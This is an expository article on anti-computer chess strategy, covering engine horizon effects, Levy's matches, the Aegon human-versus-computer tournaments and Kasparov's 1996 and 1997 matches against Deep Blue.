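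In the winning plan, the king first moves away from the centre. The king then goes round the blocked pawns by way of a3 and attacks black pawns that no other pawn defends. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, calculated in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that the king needs five moves to reach c5 and that White captures the pawn on e6 by the tenth move at the latest. A five-ply search ends after White's third move, with the king on a3 at the edge of the board, but the capture may not come until ply 19.

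A person can find the plan without counting plies. Black's king has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop the f-pawn from becoming a queen, so its exact square among them does not matter while White's king walks to c5. McCarthy notes that if White's king started on h3, the win would take 14 moves but would be no harder for a human to find. A program that relies on search would have to look eight plies deeper to cover the four extra moves.

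Berliner wanted programs to check for tactics first and, if there were none, to look for a better square for each piece. They could then test whether the piece could reach that square by moving it around the board and ignoring the opponent's replies. They would still need to judge whether the position was a win. If White has another pawn on b4 and Black has one on b5, the game is a draw, although White is a pawn ahead.

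Human players could create such problems deliberately. Mueller (2002), annotating one of world champion Vladimir Kramnik's match games, described a defensive set-up that only very long-term plans could break down.

### Material that is worth less than its points

Chess players often give up a pawn, or a rook for a bishop or knight, in return for a lasting advantage that wins nothing immediately. Suppose Black gives up a rook for a knight and a pawn. By Shannon's values, White is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 point ahead. The pawns are locked, so White's remaining rook has only three legal moves, while Black's knight has a secure central square and eight legal moves. At 0.1 point per move, Black's five extra moves reduce White's lead to half a point, so an engine playing White will still accept the trade.

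But if no file ever opens, the rook may never do anything useful, and White may be worse for the rest of the game. A deeper search will not reveal this, because Black is not threatening to win the rook back.

Engines could also underrate a single pawn. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn that Black cannot stop from becoming a queen, and Black has three passed pawns that are too far back to matter. Berliner had no doubt that every program of the day would refuse a draw as Black, because it would count three passed pawns against one.

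Evaluation functions had similar trouble with slow attacks on the king. They could count the pawns in front of it, but Berliner wrote that no program of 1974 could judge well a king with no pieces nearby to defend it, or the way several pieces work together. Judging either means finding out how fast the pieces can arrive, which takes more searching and is too slow to do inside an evaluation function.

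Engines still had this weakness after players could no longer exploit it. In 2017 Devangshu Datta, a chess columnist for Business Standard, wrote that even strong engines misjudged the King's Indian Defence, an opening in which the players attack slowly on opposite sides of the board. They rated the game as roughly equal until one side suddenly won. Datta also thought engines could misjudge sacrifices made for long-term compensation, though they had improved much and sometimes played such sacrifices themselves.

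The largest errors came in fortresses, positions in which the side with less material cannot lose because the opponent cannot break through. The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure* describes one in which Black's two rooks and bishop are stuck behind a wall of pawns, so White can draw by doing nothing. But most computers captured a rook with a pawn, because this left White one rook behind instead of two. The capture opened the wall and allowed Black to break through and win. Some programmers had added special rules for completely blocked pawns, but these failed if a white bishop replaced one pawn in the wall.

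An engine can score a blocked position wrongly and still play the right moves. Datta discusses a blocked position by the physicist Roger Penrose that every engine scored as winning for Black, but an engine playing White found all the right moves and drew. A wrong score causes trouble when the engine can still choose whether to enter or leave the blocked position.

Guid and Bratko examine a position in which White can capture a queen with a knight, as every leading engine of 2012 did. After Black recaptures and the pawns lock, White has a queen against a bishop but can't break through. The correct plan is to leave Black's queen alone, bring up the king and reroute the knight. This takes seven quiet moves, after which White wins the pawn on a5 and the game. Engines missed the plan because it was long and because they scored the blocked position as an easy win.

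### Why fewer legal moves did not help enough

Locked pawns should help an engine in one respect. They leave fewer legal moves, so the engine can search deeper while examining the same number of positions.

Brute force eventually solved Berliner's king march. At the 1989 world computer championship, McCarthy asked some of the participants to give it to their programs, and all of them found the solution within 3 to 20 seconds. McCarthy gives much of the credit to transposition tables, which store positions the engine has already searched so that it need not search them again when a different order of moves reaches them. With only the two kings moving, at most 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 different positions can arise before a pawn moves or is captured. Belle, the strongest chess machine of the early 1980s, had failed to solve the position when its transposition tables were not working.

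A closed middlegame offers no such shortcut. There are few captures, so most of the pieces are still on the board, and ten pieces with ten available squares each can stand in roughly 10^10 arrangements. The gain in depth is also modest. The table uses the 630 million positions that Deep Fritz could examine in three minutes, and takes the effective branching factor as the square root of the number of legal moves.

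| Average legal moves | Effective branching factor | Search depth in plies |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 20.8 |

If the number of legal moves drops from 35 to 20, the engine can search about two plies deeper, which gives it one more move of warning in the eight-move attack. To find the loss from the start, it would need an average of only about seven legal moves per position, which is typical of simple endings with few pieces. Selective search reached deeper than these estimates, but not in every line.

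Searching deeper does even less to correct a wrong score. In Guid and Bratko's example, Rybka's score after the queen capture stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini, also gave nearly constant scores beyond a certain depth in 12 fortresses from an endgame manual. The sample is small, and Guid and Bratko chose positions that an expert had already identified as fortresses. But both engines had this fault even though they were stronger than nearly all the engines that people had beaten with closed positions.

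In *Chess Pure Strategies Are Probably Chaotic*, the physicist Chaves says that wrong scores persist at any depth, calls this a "receding horizon", and attributes it to chess being mathematically chaotic, which is a conjecture.

Some direct evidence suggests that engines handled pawn levers, pawn moves that challenge the opponent's pawns, less well than tactics. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec gave six commercial programs from 1987 to 1991 two minutes on each of 24 positions, half tactical and half calling for a pawn lever. The programs scored between 7 and 12 out of 12 on tactics, but between 3 and 5 on levers. M-Chess, the best overall, solved every tactical position but scored only 3 on the levers. Twelve positions are too few to rank the programs, and Benn and Kopec suspected that programmers had tuned their engines to this well-known test, although if they had,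 it had done little to improve the lever scores.

Guid and Bratko give an extreme example of a hidden pawn break. White appears unable to get past a barrier, but wins with 1.g4, giving up two of the three remaining pawns to open a path. With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the move even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it chose 1.g4 at 17 plies. Selective search probably explains the difference. A pawn sacrifice scores badly until the search is deep enough to find the win, so Rybka had probably been searching 1.g4 to much less than the nominal 30 plies. Scoring every move exactly solves this, but takes far longer, often too long for a tournament game.

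## What rules did players follow against computers, and how did they score?

In 1978 David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), won a match against the strongest program of the day, largely by waiting for it to make mistakes. Ten years earlier he had bet several artificial intelligence researchers, including John McCarthy and Donald Michie, that no program would beat him in a match within a decade. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* gives the stake as £1,250. Levy was then earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess Part 5*. He had also won three earlier challenges of two games each. In each one, he took the first game and the program's team conceded the second.

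The program in 1978 was Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe in Minnesota and sent its moves to Toronto over an open telephone line. Levy wrote in The Spectator (1978) that he underestimated a piece sacrifice in the first game and let the program reach an overwhelming position. The program then mishandled the position and failed to win an ending with three extra pawns, and the game was drawn. Levy won the next two games with what he called his anti-computer strategy, "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully", until the program spoiled its own position. The Spectator (1989) gives the motto as "do nothing — but do it very well".

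Levy needed half a point more to win the bet. In the fourth game he tried the Latvian Gambit, a sharp opening in which Black offers a pawn on the second move, and lost. He won the fifth, which ended the match at 3½–1½.

Levy got into trouble only in the two games where he allowed tactical play, but his score doesn't show that waiting helped him. His international rating was 2320, and the previous version of the program, Chess 4.6, was rated 2040 on the American scale. If the two scales are roughly comparable, with a 280-point lead he should have scored about 83 per cent, or 4.2 points from five games. He scored 3½.

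In 1984 Levy beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion, 4–0. In December 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, although he had prepared with Danny Kopec. The Chessprogramming wiki describes him as rusty and prone to blunders in that match, so the result is weak evidence that the strategy had failed.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Hartston (1995) wrote in *Chess* that every grandmaster knew how to play against computers. Kasparov later gave his own summary of the strategy. The rules all follow from how engines chose their moves.

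| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Leave the opening book early | Without stored moves, the engine has to judge a quiet position by its own formula |
| Lock the centre | With few captures available, the engine's search ends before anything happens |
| Avoid tactics early on | The engine makes almost no mistakes in short forcing lines, and people make many |
| Manoeuvre and wait | The engine has to move even when it has no plan, and it may make pawn moves that it cannot take back |
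| Open the position only when the attack is ready | By the time the engine finds the danger, its pieces cannot get back to defend |

Some of the rules are older than Levy's match. *David vs. 12 Goliaths* (Newborn, 1977) describes an exhibition in which Levy played 12 programs at once. The advice there was already to take programs out of their opening book early and play closed positional games. The Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel was still relying on the first rule in 1997, when he beat the program Comet and said that nothing good had happened to it once it was out of its book.

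Levy explained the rule about tactics in a 1979 interview with Omni magazine, reposted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He divided chess into strategy and tactics, and said that when a machine won with a spectacular sacrifice, it had simply calculated the result. A player who invites such positions is competing at what the engine does best.

The hard part was holding back for hours. The Spectator (1989) warned that a stronger player with less experience of computers might try some tactics before the machine had made a mistake, and get lost in the complications. David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, did something similar at The Hague in 1990. In the game given in Berliner (1990), *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, he opened the centre within five moves, took a pawn with his queen on move 9, and resigned after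 HiTech's 24th move. Two years later he won the same tournament, winning all six of his games.

Locking the pawns did not rule out tactics either. In 1995 the English grandmaster John Nunn, whom Hartston counted among the most awkward opponents for a computer, lost to the program Quest. Hartston's next column (1995) gives the moves. Quest pushed its h-pawn to h6, and Nunn closed that side of the board by advancing the g-pawn in front of his own king. Quest then captured a protected pawn with 16.Nxd5. If Nunn had taken the knight, a bishop sacrifice on h7 would have led to checkmate. Three moves later Quest gave up a bishop for the pawn on g5 and broke through. Hartston thought the sacrifice would have been speculative for a human, but that the machine had probably calculated it at least six moves ahead.

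People sometimes won by ignoring the rules. The Independent's *Chess* column on the 1993 event describes Alexander Münninghoff's win against a Saitek computer. Münninghoff began with a wild pawn sacrifice and was doing badly by move 9. He then pushed a pawn to d6 and let the machine take a rook. The pawn cramped Black's pieces for most of the game, and Münninghoff won in 31 moves. The computer had made the familiar mistake of gaining material but giving up something its formula valued too little.

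An engine could also weaken its own position and still win. At the same tournament, HiTech beat Jannes van der Wal, a former world draughts champion, even though he got it to put four pawns on one file, a very weak pawn structure.

### Should the queens come off?

Players did not agree on whether to exchange queens. The queen gives most of the checks and double attacks, so without queens a person has much less to overlook. Programmers had also noticed this effect. In a discussion that follows Maeser (1994), in *AEGON Tournament*, Hyatt explained that Cray Blitz often gave its highest scores to opening lines with a forced queen trade and many other exchanges, which led to drawish-looking positions. He got better results by making the program play sharper lines that it scored lower.

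Roberto Cifuentes, a Chilean grandmaster living in the Netherlands, played safely against a Mephisto Berlin Professional in 1995. The machine's operator recalls the game in *Reviewing the 10th AEGON Computer Chess Tournament (1995!)* (van Son, 2014). The players traded queens on move 5, Cifuentes later gave up a rook for a bishop, and the machine's side resigned after 59 moves.

The argument for keeping queens on is that exchanges, like locked pawns, let the engine search deeper. If 10 of the 35 legal moves belong to the queen, the estimate used for locked pawns gives a search depth of 12.6 plies without queens, instead of 11.4. The engine would then see about half a move further ahead, which seems a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of removing the most dangerous piece.

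A better reason for keeping the queen is that a slow attack on the king usually needs it. Zsofia Polgar showed this against Mephisto Genius in 1995. She chose a quiet opening, and the position was not fully locked, but Black's pieces had nothing to attack. On move 13 Genius could have captured a pawn and then exchanged queens, as the annotator in The Independent's *Etcetera* recommended, but it moved a rook. Polgar gained space with her f-pawn, moved her queen to h4 and her knight to e4, and advanced her g-pawn to g6. She didn't open the position until move 25, when she sacrificed a bishop, and Genius lost seven moves later.

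Whether a player should trade queens depended on their plan. A player with a lasting advantage in an ending could trade them to reduce the risk, while a player preparing an attack would be giving up the main attacking piece. It is hard to tell from published wins which choice worked better overall. In both of Bronstein's 1993 wins reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, the queens were exchanged after he had won a piece for some pawns, when any strong player would have traded them against any opponent.

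### HIARCS against van der Wiel

Van der Wiel played Black against HIARCS, one of the strongest commercial programs, in the game that decided first place at The Hague in 1995. He kept the queens on the board. The Independent's *Chess* column on the game summarized the method as "Keep the position closed, manoeuvre patiently, avoid tactics".

**Moves 1–5.** The game began 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e5, leaving White's pawns on d4 and e5 and Black's on d5 and e6 blocking each other. After 4...b6 5.Qg4 the queen attacked the pawn on g7, and van der Wiel defended it with 5...Bf8, returning the bishop to its starting square. With the centre blocked, White had no quick way to exploit the two lost moves, which could have been fatal in an open position.

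**Moves 6–13.** Van der Wiel exchanged his light-squared bishop, which his own pawns were blocking. The exchange left a knight on a6, at the edge of the board, so he brought it back to b8 and out again to c6. HIARCS meanwhile advanced its h-pawn to h4, castled kingside, and pushed the pawn to h5. Nothing forced these pawn advances, and the pawn could not move back to protect the king.

From move 14, Black placed a rook on g8, castled queenside and developed the remaining bishop, then played the pawn break 17...g5. HIARCS captured en passant and Black recaptured on move 18, which left a black pawn on h6 as the only pawn on the h-file. White's king was on h2 and its queen on h3.

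**Moves 19–25.** HIARCS pushed another pawn away from its king with 19.g4 and won the h6 pawn with its bishop. Van der Wiel answered 20...Rh8. The bishop could not leave the h-file without exposing the queen behind it, so HIARCS spent several moves defending the bishop. Meanwhile, van der Wiel put his second rook on the h-file.

**Moves 26–35.** With 26...Bxg5 Black captured the pawn defending the trapped bishop. After 27.Nxg5 Rxh6 material was level, but White's king had only one pawn near it, and Black's queen soon joined the rooks on the h-file. HIARCS gave up a rook for a knight on move 34 and resigned after Black's next move, when Black was about to advance another pawn and attack the knight in front of White's king.

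The line runs 16 plies from the capture on h6 to the move that won the bishop back. Deep Fritz's search depth seven years later was estimated at about 11 plies, so HIARCS had little chance of searching to the end of the line when it took the pawn. But a search that deep would have shown only that the material came out even. The more serious damage was to the king's shelter, which HIARCS had begun to weaken by moving its h-pawn long before there was any line to calculate.

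Van der Wiel avoided tactics only until he had prepared the file where they would take place. The game ends with a pin, a sacrifice and an attack on the king.

### Twelve years of Aegon tournaments

That game came from the largest series of contests between people and engines. According to Chess for All Ages' *Computer Chess in the Early 1990s* (2015), members of the Dutch computer chess association organised a tournament each year from 1986 to 1997 at the headquarters of the insurance company Aegon in The Hague. Equal numbers of people and programs took part, and people played only programs. The tournament used the Swiss system, which pairs opponents with similar scores. It normally had six rounds, but had seven in 1986 and five in 1989. In 1995 each side had an hour and a half for the whole game, plus 15 seconds per move that they could not save up.

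The table converts each total into the rating gap that would predict it, by turning the Elo formula round:

D = 400 × log₁₀(computers' points / humans' points)

| Year | Players per side | Humans | Computers | Rating gap | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 11 | 41½ | 35½ | Humans +27 | van der Vliet, 6/7 |
| 1987 | 13 | 39½ | 38½ | Humans +4 | Voorn, 6/6 |
| 1988 | 16 | 53 | 43 | Humans +36 | Jongsma, 6/6 |
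| 1989 | 16 | 57½ | 23 | Humans +159 | van den Berg and van der Vliet, 5/5 |
| 1990 | 14 | 47 | 37 | Humans +42 | Piket and Blokhuis, 5/6 |
| 1991 | 20 | 74 | 46 | Humans +83 | van der Wiel, 6/6 |
| 1992 | 24 | 84 | 60 | Humans +58 | Bronstein, 6/6 |
| 1993 | 32 | 93½ | 98½ | Computers +9 | Bronstein and Nunn, 5½/6 |
| 1994 | 38 | 114 | 114 | 0 | Christiansen and Nunn, 5½/6 |
| 1995 | 48 | 132 | 155 | Computers +28 | van der Wiel, 5½/6 |
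| 1996 | 50 | 137½ | 162½ | Computers +29 | Seirawan, 6/6 |
| 1997 | 50 | 148½ | 151½ | Computers +3 | Kosashvili, 6/6 |

The totals for 1989 and 1995 look wrong. In 1989 a communications failure stopped HiTech's game against Bert Kieboom. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989*, the organisers gave Kieboom the point and let HiTech play an extra game, which added half a point to the computers' score. The 1995 total is a point short because the score Hartston reports for the third round, which a power cut interrupted, adds up to 47 instead of 48.

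The computers first won the Aegon tournament in 1993, by 98½–93½, according to The Independent's column that year. The 32 human scores in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1993* add up to 93½, which confirms the result. One of the 32 "computers" was Drei Hirn, in which a person chose between the moves of two programs. Without its six games, the machines would still have led 94½–91½. The Chesspedia dates their first win to 1996, but that was their third, because they also won in 1995.

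The 29-point gap in 1996 is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the score ratio, 162.5 / 137.5. It is a small lead for 300 games. If about a quarter of games between equal sides are drawn, luck typically moves a 300-game total up or down by 7 or 8 points, and the computers finished 12½ above half. In 1997 they finished only 1½ above half. Jaap van den Herik, a professor of artificial intelligence, had predicted at the opening that they would win 170–130.

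### What the totals leave out

The best human scored at least five-sixths of the possible points every year, even when the computers won overall. The 1996 gap is an average over 50 people of very different strengths, so it is a poor measure of how Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who won all six of his games, compared with the programs he beat.

Scores depended heavily on the strength of the human player. In Van Son's six games with the Mephisto Berlin in 1995, the machine won all three against amateurs and lost all three against titled players. In the first round in 1997, the 12 grandmasters scored 10½ points out of 12, while the other 38 people scored 16 out of 38. In 1995, humans lost 155–132 at The Hague but won 23½–12½ at the Harvard Cup, an American event in which grandmasters faced programs.

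The organisers also changed the human side, drawing at first mostly on local players and specialists in beating computers, then inviting more and more titled players. This hid some of the machines' progress. Eight people entered individually in both 1989 and 1991, according to the 1989 table and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1991*. They scored 30½ out of 40 (76 per cent) in 1989, including Kieboom's point from the unplayed game, and 26 out of 48 (54 per cent) in 1991. The human side's overall score fell only from 71 to 62 per cent, because van der Wiel and other strong newcomers offset much of the decline.

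The record of one specialist, Martin Voorn, fell much further. He won all six games in 1987, scored 3 out of 5 in 1989 and lost all six in 1993. This suggests, though only weakly, that what worked against the programs of 1987 was not enough against those of 1993. Anyone picked out for a perfect score is likely to do worse later.

The programs' ratings rose while the totals fluctuated. Rebel, a leading Dutch program, achieved performance ratings (the rating implied by a tournament's results) of 2470, 2473, 2530 and 2619 from 1994 to 1997. Its programmer supplied these figures, each based on six games. The computers' lead almost vanished in 1997, when the human side included 12 grandmasters and 11 International Masters.

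These scores do not show how much the rules helped. Specialists chose to enter because they liked playing computers and were good at it, and Berliner described the humans of 1990 as "well versed in playing computers". The tables do not record who played anti-computer chess and who played normally. A grandmaster who locked the centre and won might have won just as easily in an open game. Measuring the effect of the rules would have required the same players to face the same program repeatedly, using each style in turn.

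Individual games give better evidence that the method could work, especially when the programmer recognised the mistake. In the last round in 1997, MIT's Cilkchess needed only a draw against the International Master Johan van Mil to finish as the best computer. Its programmer, Don Dailey, told MIT News' *LCS software checks in at chess tournament* that he saw the fatal error coming but knew the program could not, because the consequence was "beyond our horizon". Van Mil had seen it too. According to the article, Cilkchess searched ten moves ahead, which at 2.5 million positions a second almost certainly means ten plies. By Dailey's account, the danger was too far ahead for the program to see, rather than a loss it had tried to delay.

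The conditions in The Hague may also have lowered the humans' scores. Mader (1997) reported complaints from Alex Kure, a computer expert rated about 2200, that many of the human players chatted with the operators during play and that the organisers allowed smoking. Kure had scored 1½ out of 6 and was pleased with it. Mader thought the machines would have done worse under real tournament conditions.

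## Why did the approach work for Kasparov in 1996 and fail in 1997?

Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. He won the first 4–2, in Philadelphia in February 1996, and lost the second 2½–3½, in New York in May 1997. He began using anti-computer play after losing the first game in Philadelphia, and he continued to use it in New York. Between the matches, IBM's team rebuilt much of the machine and Kasparov moved further away from his usual openings, so the change in results has more than one possible cause.

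### Two versions of Deep Blue

Campbell and colleagues, who built the machine, treat the 1996 and 1997 versions as distinct systems.

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Features in the evaluation function | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |

The 1997 machine searched close to 200 million positions a second only when the position was quiet. In positions with long forcing lines it averaged about 100 million, and over the longer searches of the match it averaged 126 million. In three minutes it searched every line to about 12 plies, and forcing lines much deeper.

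The machine's extra speed explains little of the change in result, since doubling the speed adds less than half a ply. The builders had already decided the search was good enough and spent most of the 15 months between the matches on the evaluation function. Hsu blamed the 1996 defeat partly on gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, and he designed the new chip to hold as much knowledge as possible, with speed as a secondary goal (Hsu, 1999).

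Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0 in a test before the first match, and the team later hired him. The team added some new features to address mistakes from the Kasparov games and others to address mistakes from practice games against Benjamin. An automatic tuning tool also showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, so the team raised them.

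Deep Blue gave a rook behind its own pawn about half the usual open-file bonus if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, because the rook's side could then open the file whenever it chose.

Deep Blue also had guidance for games in which an opponent left its opening book early. The book held only about 4,000 positions, but the machine could draw on 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or successfully. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left the machine without its book, and these bonuses alone kept it on accepted opening moves until move 13.

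### What Kasparov learned in 1996

In the first game, which he lost, Kasparov answered 1.e4 c5 2.c3 with 2...d5. The Independent's columnist called this a good move but wrong against a machine, because it opened the position. On move 23 Deep Blue offered a pawn, breaking up Kasparov's pawns and exposing his king. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he might have offered the pawn himself but had thought no computer would.

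Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back within six moves, so by its calculation it had sacrificed nothing. This reassured him, because if the move came from calculation, the machine should still play badly where there was nothing to calculate. For the rest of the match he avoided giving it "any concrete goal to calculate toward", and it played without a clear plan. He scored four points from the remaining five games.

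The last game shows the method best. Kasparov had White and needed only a draw to win the match. Deep Blue lost time by moving its c-pawn to c6 and then, three moves later, to c5. After a pawn exchange, White's pawn on d4 and Black's on d5 blocked each other. The players then made no captures between move 16 and move 34, a stretch of 34 plies, which is nearly three times the depth to which even the faster 1997 machine searched every line.

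Kasparov used those moves to advance his queenside pawns. His pawn move to a3 drove Black's bishop from b4 to a5, and his pawn move to b4 drove it to c7. The c-pawn went to c5 on move 22, and the a- and b-pawns followed. Meanwhile, Deep Blue moved one rook from d8 to e8 and the other from c8 back to its starting square, a8. Kasparov attacked the bishop again with 30.b6, and it retreated to b8, next to the rook on a8.

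Black's bishop and rook never moved again. White's pawns guarded a7, c7 and d6, so the bishop had no safe square, and the rook could move only to a7, where a pawn would take it. Material was still level, and a formula like Shannon's would deduct very little for a permanently trapped rook.

Kasparov didn't open the position until move 40, when he gave up a pawn on c6. Deep Blue's team resigned three moves later, although the machine was a pawn ahead. Kasparov was ready to exchange queens and push his b-pawn to b7, where it would attack both rooks.

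### The plan works once more

Kasparov prepared for the rematch in the same way. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, which he wrote for Time after the match, he summed up the conventional wisdom as "avoid early confrontations, play a slow game, try to out-maneuver the machine". Under this approach, the player should provoke positional mistakes from the machine and then make no tactical mistakes when the game opens up. By his own account, this worked perfectly in game 1 but not in any later game.

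In game 1 Kasparov had White and developed quietly behind his pawns. On move 13 he put a knight on h4, threatening to trade it for a bishop. Deep Blue attacked the knight with 13...g5, and Kasparov moved it back to f3. This took him two moves, but Black's g-pawn no longer sheltered the king and could not return. Neither side captured anything until move 19.

Deep Blue then advanced its pawns to g4, f5 and e4 and forced the position open. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the commentators began to worry about Kasparov. He let Deep Blue win a rook for a bishop and a pawn. By Shannon's values that put Deep Blue a point ahead, but Kasparov now had pawns on f5 and g6, close to Deep Blue's king, and no black pawn could stop them. The players exchanged queens, the two pawns advanced, and Deep Blue's team resigned when one reached g7.

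Engines had long misjudged this kind of trade, but this one did not win by force. Schaeffer and Plaat add that, according to later analysis, Deep Blue could have drawn after the queen exchange if it had searched a few plies deeper.

### A closed position that suited the machine

In game 2 Kasparov had Black and chose a closed line of the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which most pawns can stay on the board for a long time. Khodarkovsky, who was on Kasparov's team, and Shamkovich call this an obvious choice given his anti-computer strategy in *A new era*. By move 16 White's pawns on d5 and e4 were blocking Black's on d6 and e5, and The Independent remarked that Kasparov had the uninspiring position he was looking for.

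A locked centre favours the player with more space and better pawn breaks. Kasparov had these advantages in the last game of 1996, but in this game Deep Blue had them and could attack on the queenside with its a-pawn and on the kingside with its f-pawn. Kasparov closed the queenside further with 23...c4 and never got a pawn break of his own. His pieces stood on the back two ranks for most of the game.

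Deep Blue had played 19.a4, attacking the pawn on b5, while the stored grandmaster games were still influencing its moves. It then left both pawns in place for 17 moves and put its rooks behind the a-pawn, on a3 and a1. The a-file was still closed, but the pawn on a4 could capture on b5, so Deep Blue's evaluation gave the rooks about half the value of being on an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critical in the game. It rewarded the machine for preparing the file before opening it, a reward that earlier engines had often lacked.

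Deep Blue's 36th and 37th moves shocked Kasparov. White could have won two pawns by bringing the queen to b6 and then capturing on b5 and a6. According to John Nunn's notes, reproduced in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), Black would then have pushed the e-pawn and gained active play for the queen and bishop. Most programs of 1997, including Fritz and HIARCS, immediately chose to take the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4, which blocked the e-pawn and left Black without active play. White's queen and rook entered along the a-file.

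Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in this, while Schaeffer and Plaat attribute it to the machine's search. Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper and reached Black's counterplay. The program had a rule to keep searching past its normal time if the score of its best move dropped by 15 hundredths of a pawn or more. Schaeffer and Plaat say it spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4, instead of the usual three. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the long search two moves earlier, at 35.Bxd6.

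Later engines make the choice less mysterious. Silver found that the leading programs of 2015 all played 36.axb5 too. Analysis by Komodo 8, one of those programs, showed that the queen move was also strong if White followed it with Be4 instead of taking every pawn. So Deep Blue had more than one good continuation, and its search was deep enough to reject the bad one.

Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Analysts soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check after 45...Qe3, which gives up a bishop. The line ran slightly beyond Deep Blue's search, and Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that it included quiet moves. Anti-computer players hoped for this kind of oversight by the machine, but Kasparov wrote that he had trusted Deep Blue not to miss such a draw.

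After game 3, Kasparov suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. Benjamin replied in a comment on Silver's article that every move in the logs was the machine's first choice just before it played it. Chabris reports that the appeals committee found no cheating.

### Unfamiliar openings

Kasparov began game 3 with 1.d3, a move grandmasters rarely play first, to get Deep Blue out of its opening book. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) compared Deep Blue's logs from games 3 and 4 with analysis by Komodo, a modern engine. On move 16 of game 3, as Deep Blue's search deepened from six plies to nine, it switched from one rook move to another, then to a pawn move, and finally to moving its king into the corner. It scored each of these moves between −0.01 and +0.12 when it preferred them. Nunn thought the king move showed that the machine could not find a plan. But Komodo still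 rated the position as about equal afterwards, so the wasted move had barely hurt Deep Blue's position. The game was a draw.

In game 4 Kasparov answered 1.e4 with 1...c6 and 2.d4 with 2...d6, which Nunn describes as sticking to his anti-computer opening strategy. Deep Blue pushed the pawns in front of its own king, and Schaeffer and Plaat judged that Kasparov got a large advantage. He was short of time, exchanged into an ending and drew. Nunn believed in 1998 that 51...d4 would have won, but Komodo later found a defence, 52.Rh6, which Deep Blue had already planned to play, according to its logs.

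Game 5 started with the same quiet opening as game 1. Deep Blue offered a bad exchange of queens on move 29 and soon had the worse position. The next part of the series, *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015), found that Kasparov would have won with 44.Rg7+, but he moved a knight instead. Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997) describes how Deep Blue ignored a pawn about to become a queen and brought up its king, which forced a draw by repeated checks.

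Kasparov therefore stood better at some point in each of these three games, yet he scored only 1½ points from them. His slow play still led Deep Blue into positional mistakes, though smaller ones than in 1996. To win, he eventually had to open the position and play accurate tactics, as the method had always required. This was much harder in 1997 because, once the position opened, Deep Blue defended by calculation better than any earlier computer opponent.

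Kasparov's strange openings did avoid the opening preparation aimed specifically at him, none of which came up in the match, according to Campbell and colleagues. But Seirawan, in *1997 Rematch*, thought that in outwitting the computer Kasparov had also reached positions that did not suit him. Schaeffer and Plaat noticed that he lost games 2 and 6 in openings that his rival Anatoly Karpov played as Black and that Kasparov knew mainly from White's side.

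### The sixth game

With the match tied at 2½–2½, Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played. On move 7 he pushed his h-pawn to attack a knight on g5. Players usually chose 7...Bd6 first and pushed the pawn afterwards. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight with 8.Nxe6, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the centre, and he resigned after Deep Blue's 19th move.

Most observers, including Seirawan and The Independent's columnist, believed Kasparov had mixed up his moves, and Chabris reports that Kasparov's spokesman confirmed this. But Cape Argus (2024), drawing on Hsu's book about the project, says the pawn move was part of Kasparov's preparation. Kasparov later gave a similar explanation, saying he had expected an engine not to give up a knight without a concrete gain. The Spectator (1997) adds that Gennadi Timoshenko, a grandmaster and Kasparov's former assistant, had tried the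 same variation in October 1996 against Fritz and a human helper.

If this version is right, anti-computer reasoning led directly to the loss. An engine of that period might well have evaluated the sacrifice as unsound and retreated the knight, leaving Black comfortable. Deep Blue played the sacrifice without evaluating it, because its programmers had stored the move in advance.

Seirawan thought Kasparov could still have caused Deep Blue problems with an anti-computer defence. He suggested the waiting move 11...a5, though he did not guarantee it would work. The move would invite Deep Blue to win the queen for a rook and bishop, but it had already sacrificed a knight, so it would then have given up too much. Kasparov instead played 11...b5, which opened lines towards his own king.

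### Weighing the explanations

After losing the 1997 match, Kasparov concluded that "there should be no special anticomputer strategy" and that he had to play great chess to beat Deep Blue. He was also asking for a rematch, and both the loss and that request may have influenced his judgement. His conclusion fits game 6 and the middle of game 2 but fits game 1 badly. In games 3 to 5 he gained advantages but did not convert them into wins.

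The first 44 moves of game 2 are the best evidence that Deep Blue was stronger in 1997. Kasparov was leading 1–0, had the type of position he wanted and had not yet lost confidence, so nerves are a poor explanation for his play. Deep Blue outplayed him because it had the better side of a closed position and its evaluation function now included some of the knowledge that position required.

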